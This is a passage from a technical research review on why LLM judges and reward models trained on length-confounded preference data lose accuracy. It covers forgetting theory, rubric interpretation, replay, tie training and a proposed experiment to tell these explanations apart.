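Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theory that could connect the two explanations. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning on one task can destroy a network's features for another task if the two sets of features overlap.

In their setting, an answer is a list of numbers x, and its true reward is a sum over several tasks:

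reward(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction, and θ·x measures how far the answer lies along it. One direction might stand for accuracy and another for clarity. The model is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. Each neuron has its own direction and is useful for a task to the extent that it points along that task's θ. Fine-tuning then uses labels for only one target task. The labels are correct apart from random noise, and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions.

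Training pulls every neuron towards the target direction, at a rate roughly proportional to

(neuron's current overlap with the target direction)^(p − 1)

where p is greater than 2 and reflects how hard the target is to detect. Neurons that start closer therefore turn much faster. The target's own neurons start with little overlap, because pretraining has found only the general region in which the target direction lies. Neurons that already serve a similar task can start closer than that.

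In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, p is 4, the two tasks' directions overlap by 0.3, and the target's own neurons typically start with an overlap of about 0.09. Cubing the overlaps gives 0.027 and 0.0007, a ratio of nearly 40. The other task's group has eight times as many neurons, which weakens the pull on each one, but the pull is still about five times as strong as on the target's neurons. The other task's neurons reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the target direction before the target's neurons had finished learning. The theorem covers any task whose direction overlaps with the target's more than two random directions in that region would overlap with each other, and it implies that a constant fraction of the task's neurons end up pointing the wrong way. Labels for the target carry no information about the other task, so more of the same training can't repair the damage.

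If training teaches a judge to rely on length, and the network's features for length overlap with those it uses to check an argument, that training could overwrite the checking features and erase the skill. The loss would then result from the choice of shortcut, and a shortcut with little connection to quality, such as a random tag, should do less harm.

That step goes beyond the theorem. Awano and Suzuki call features "correlated" when their directions overlap inside the network. In confounded data, two properties vary together across the training pairs, and the theorem's inputs have no such pattern. Properties that often occur together in text may well have overlapping features, but the proof doesn't establish this. The proof also covers supervised training of only the first layer of a small network, and they expect that explicit regularization could prevent the forgetting.

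Their other main result is that the same network can learn the target without losing its other features when it learns from the outputs of a small specialized model, on inputs concentrated in the target's region. In the simulation, the other task's neurons kept an overlap of about 1.0 with their own direction. The forgetting therefore depended on the inputs and how training used the labels, not on the labels being imperfect. Reinforcement learning for judges is only partly similar, since the judge samples its own verdicts but the answer pairs come from a fixed dataset.

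### Judges whose weights never change

A judge with frozen weights can't forget, so if its accuracy on the same pairs changes, the cause must be its instructions. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* how instructions can pick up biases from preference data. To find out what some scalar reward models had learned, they searched for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that would make a fixed judge agree with each reward model.

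Their method, ARGO, repeats four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics. The fixed judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics. Finally, feedback on earlier attempts goes into the language model's next prompt.

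A top-scoring rubric for a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users put concrete output, such as code and lists, ahead of accuracy. It also described a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. Rubrics for a reward model based on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions. Another reward model, trained on people's choices between web pages, scored a page with a better layout higher even though its buttons were broken.

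For the ordinary users, rubrics learned from the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics learned from the users' own labels. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. Smoothing would remove random errors but keep systematic ones, such as a preference for confident answers.

A judge that follows the ordinary users' rubric could well choose a confident answer over a more accurate one. Deleting the rubric restores the original judge exactly. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rewording a rubric alone can make a judge less accurate on a particular kind of task while its benchmark scores hold up. So a judge can get worse in the way the rule explanation describes without forgetting anything.

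Training the weights may not have the same effect, but a judge with fixed weights would be a useful control. Researchers could learn a rubric from length-biased labels, give it to the original judge, and compare that judge with one trained on the same labels. If both agreed with the labels equally often, any extra loss of general evaluation ability in the trained judge would probably come from changes to its weights.

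### Replay and regularization

Replay means mixing earlier or more general data into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, even at a high learning rate, although limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable. Developers of open models rarely publish their pretraining data, but *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a substitute that combines open web text with a KL penalty. This also reduces forgetting, and it does not slow the new learning.

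These results come from models learning new tasks, not from judges trained on faulty labels. The nearest case with preference data is *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), where a model learns new facts from text and then trains on preference pairs. The preference stage accounted for about a ninth of a small total decline on six general benchmarks. Ordinary DPO and the version designed to avoid style bias caused similarly small losses. But half of the preference data was replay, and its effect on these losses is unknown.

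Replaying general text to a judge can help it keep its features, but does not train it to stop preferring longer answers. Replaying sound preference pairs from other tasks would protect its skill and also counteract that shortcut. So a recovery in accuracy with general text would favor the drift explanation, while either drift or the shortcut could explain a recovery with sound pairs.

An earlier method for scalar reward models has a similar ambiguity. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, were concerned that a new, randomly initialized output layer would distort the features beneath it. They kept the model's original text-generating layer next to the new scoring layer and trained both at once:

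loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

Both layers read the same internal features, so the features must stay useful for producing text. In the simplest version, the text loss rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a higher probability. The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The other two test sets were unfamiliar to the model.

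| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, only the scoring layer trained | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary training plus text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text loss helped more on the unfamiliar tests, by 8.4 and 3.9 points, than on the familiar one, where it added 2.7. With 400,000 pairs, the gains were 6.4, 2.2 and 1.1 points. This fits the idea that ordinary training damages general features. However, the model with frozen features did worst on every test, so keeping the old features intact is not enough. Yang and colleagues also credit the text loss with preventing the model from overfitting to spurious features. They didn't separate this effect from the preservation of general features, and neither did Le and colleagues, who anchored a reward model's activations to the original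 ones. A generative judge has no new output layer, so it may need this protection less.

### Tie training

Tie training targets the shortcut much more directly. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, first prove that ordinary preference training generally leaves some weight on a shortcut, even with unlimited data and labels that depend only on quality. For example, this can happen because preferred answers tend to be longer, or because differences in length correlate with differences in quality, so training gives length some of the credit for quality. The proofs assume a model that adds up fixed features and gives answers only moderately different scores.

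The remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the shortcut. The trainer picks the winner of each tie at random, mixes the ties with the ordinary pairs, and trains as usual. If m is the gap between the scores of the two answers in a tie, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ ln σ(m) − ½ ln σ(−m)

where σ(m) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a lead of m. The loss is 1.55 when the gap is 3 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the gap is zero. Since the answers are equally good, the model can close the gap only by relying less on whatever else distinguishes them. Its use of quality stays the same because quality doesn't differ within the pair.

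The theorem guarantees that ties reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, subject to a regularity condition. In the simplest case, the ratio of the new shortcut weight to the old one is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, λ is the variance of the shortcut difference in those pairs, and τ is its variance in the ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and the two variances are equal, the limit is 75% of the old weight. If the variance in the ties is five times as large, the limit drops to 37.5%, so ties work best when their answers differ strongly in the shortcut.

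Moya and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that recommends one of two hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but building age, lobby size and similar details correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model was right 92.3% of the time when the correlation held, 74.0% when it was absent and 64.2% when it was reversed. With ties, the figures were 92.4%, 82.9% and 86.7%.

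The 22.5-point gain on the reversed test is good evidence for the rule explanation in this setting. The random labels on the ties contained no information about which hotel was better, so the model must have learned to tell from the ordinary pairs. Much of the original error came from shortcuts that outweighed what it had learned. The task is close to judging, since the model chooses between two options. But the model was trained by DPO on sound labels. The published results also don't cover other skills, so a separate loss from drift could have gone unnoticed.

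Tie training in this form would not work for a judge trained by GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. If six of eight sampled verdicts on a tie favor the longer answer, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 when the random label agrees with it and −0.58 when it doesn't. The two labels are equally likely, so the updates cancel on average and the preference for length remains. Unlike GRPO's reward, DPO's loss is asymmetric, in that a confident wrong choice raises it by more than a confident right choice lowers it.

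One way around this would be to let a generative judge declare a tie and reward it for doing so correctly. Another would be to have it state a probability for each answer and lose reward in proportion to the squared error, which makes 50% the best response on a tie. Srivastava and colleagues have done something similar by training a reward model on explicit tie labels. Some of their ties pair two answers with an unrelated question, so neither answer is useful. If a model has learned to reward bullet points, these ties train it not to do so when the content is irrelevant.

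### Choosing which ties to use

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore train a model on ordinary pairs first and use it to select ties. They create each candidate tie by taking a preferred answer and changing only its spurious features. They keep the most useful candidates and train a new model on these and the ordinary pairs together.

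Their more exact selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut, which requires expensive calculations about the shape of the loss. The cheaper rule simply picks the ties with the largest score gaps. They prove that, if the differences between tied answers follow a suitable bell curve, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m / 2)

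A tie with a gap of 3 is then worth about six times as much as one with a gap of 1.

On a version of the hotel task with the correlations reversed, 500 ties chosen by the rule that needs fewer resources gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. In another task, the safe answer was always the better one, and in training it usually had more emojis. When the test reversed that pattern, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Each comparison used the same number of ties, so the difference came from whether the ties exposed the shortcut, not from the amount of extra training.

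The score gap on a tie is also a useful measurement, because it shows how much a judge relies on a shortcut separately from how well it recognizes quality. The main difficulty is making the ties. Changing an answer's length without adding information is fairly easy, but making it less flattering or less vague without changing its quality is harder. Both sets of experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled the features.

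### Balanced cues under reinforcement learning

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to weaken a shortcut in Qwen models. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions with an added claim about which answer most people choose. The claim pointed to the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so following it gave no advantage.

The model earned a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for reasoning in the required format. When the claim was wrong, the model also got a bonus for resisting the claim and a penalty for following it. When the claim was right, the model got no bonus for agreeing, but it got a penalty for answering incorrectly. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model did on two-option questions in subjects it had not trained on.

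| Test condition | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Claim that most people choose the right answer | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Claim that most people choose the wrong answer | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Irrelevant information favoring the wrong answer | 45.9% | 85.0% |
| Right answer placed second | 47.7% | 40.9% |

The model became better at resisting a misleading cue without losing accuracy elsewhere, but it still favored whichever option came first. The training data had to balance right and wrong claims. When every claim in training was wrong, the share of answers that stayed the same after a wrong claim rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but the share that stayed the same after a right claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model had learned to oppose the cue, which is another shortcut. The bonuses and penalties for resisting the cue also mattered,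 because rewarding accuracy alone left the results about the same as before training.

Wang and colleagues also read at least 50 samples of reasoning for each method. In most cases where the untrained model followed a misleading cue, it had first reached the right answer and then changed it. This model, which writes out its reasoning, seems to have had the skill to answer correctly, but the cue outweighed it. However, written reasoning may not show what determined the answer.

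For judges, the two-weight model predicts that reinforcement learning would succeed with balanced, correctly labeled pairs where it fails with random ties. With a quality weight of 2 and a length weight of 3, the average push on the length weight is ½ × (0.0066 − 0.197), or about −0.095, and the push on the quality weight is about +0.10, so the judge would rely less on length and more on quality. But if training on such pairs quickly restored the judge's accuracy, the judge could have relearned the skill, so this remedy is weaker evidence about the cause than ties are. It also requires labels that follow quality, which confounded data lacks.

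### When another shortcut takes over

A remedy can remove one shortcut without improving the judge. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using rewards from a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Both stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes.

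Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. The model probably still had most of its knowledge, and the new reward had changed how it answered open-ended questions. If so, training on trivia would be a poor remedy, and a 15-point drop wouldn't accurately measure how much the model had forgotten.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction to a reward model worked, moved the problem to another feature, or went too far. This holds even if researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench both have this limitation. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or use it to select answers, and then measure length and other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections,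 and none had enough evidence to confirm that it worked.

The harm was measured in the model that learned from the reward, not in the reward model's own verdicts. A fixed test can still show whether a judge judges the pairs in it correctly. But the result suggests that recovery tests can be ambiguous. If a judge stays inaccurate after its developers remove the length preference, it may have lost its skill, or it may now prefer confident answers.

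### An experiment that could decide

A test that could separate the two explanations might start with 10,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the longer answer is correct exactly half the time. Researchers would make three copies of the data and label one by correctness, one by length, and one at random.

All three copies have the same prompts and answers, so they are equally narrow. The length labels and the random labels agree with correctness equally often, on about half the pairs. The only systematic difference between these two sets of labels is that a judge can learn to predict the length labels but not the random ones. If the judge trained on length labels loses more general skill than the one trained on random labels, learning the shortcut must be responsible.

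The researchers would train the same capable generative judge on each copy with GRPO, using several learning rates and random seeds. A rate of 0.000001 would match J4R, Think-J and TIR-Judge, and rates three and ten times as high would show whether larger steps do more damage. Saving the judge at regular intervals would show the effect of training length.

Judges should be compared at the same KL divergence from the starting model, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence predicted forgetting across training methods and learning rates. Length is unrelated to correctness in this dataset, so the training pairs don't understate the divergence, as they can when the two are aligned. Measuring it on pairs from other tasks would still be worthwhile, because any forgetting would occur there. Random labels may never move the judge as far as length labels do, in which case the comparison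 can cover only the divergences that both judges reach.

The judges would be tested at each of these points on benchmarks from several domains, with separate results for pairs of equal length and pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Pairs of equally good answers that differ in confidence, formatting or flattery would help show whether the judges had replaced length with another shortcut. Later tests would check whether the lost skill can be recovered, using new prompts, probes and brief supervised fine-tuning on sound pairs. A model that never had the skill would go through the same tests for comparison.

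| Result at equal KL divergence | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All three judges lose about as much accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | Narrow training causes the loss, and confounding is incidental |
| Only the judge trained on length labels gets worse, and only on pairs that differ in length | Length outweighs the old skill, and the judge has forgotten little or nothing |
| The judge trained on length labels also gets worse on pairs of equal length, but a new prompt restores its accuracy | Learning the shortcut has hidden the skill |
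| It gets worse on pairs of equal length, and no recovery test helps more than it helps the comparison model | Learning the shortcut has probably erased the skill, which is catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense |
| The judges trained on length and random labels lose equally, and the one trained on sound labels loses nothing | The lack of any reward for quality causes the loss, whether or not there is a shortcut |
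| Lasting losses are greater at higher learning rates | Large steps do damage that learning the shortcut doesn't require, so a lower rate would protect the skill |

Real results would probably be mixed, but the design can still separate a loss into parts. Suppose that on unfamiliar pairs of equal length, the judge trained on random labels loses 2 points and the judge trained on length labels loses 10. Learning the shortcut then accounts for about 8 points of the loss. If a new prompt restores 6 points for the length-trained judge and none for the random-label judge, those 6 points were hidden, and at most 2 of the 8 could have been erased.
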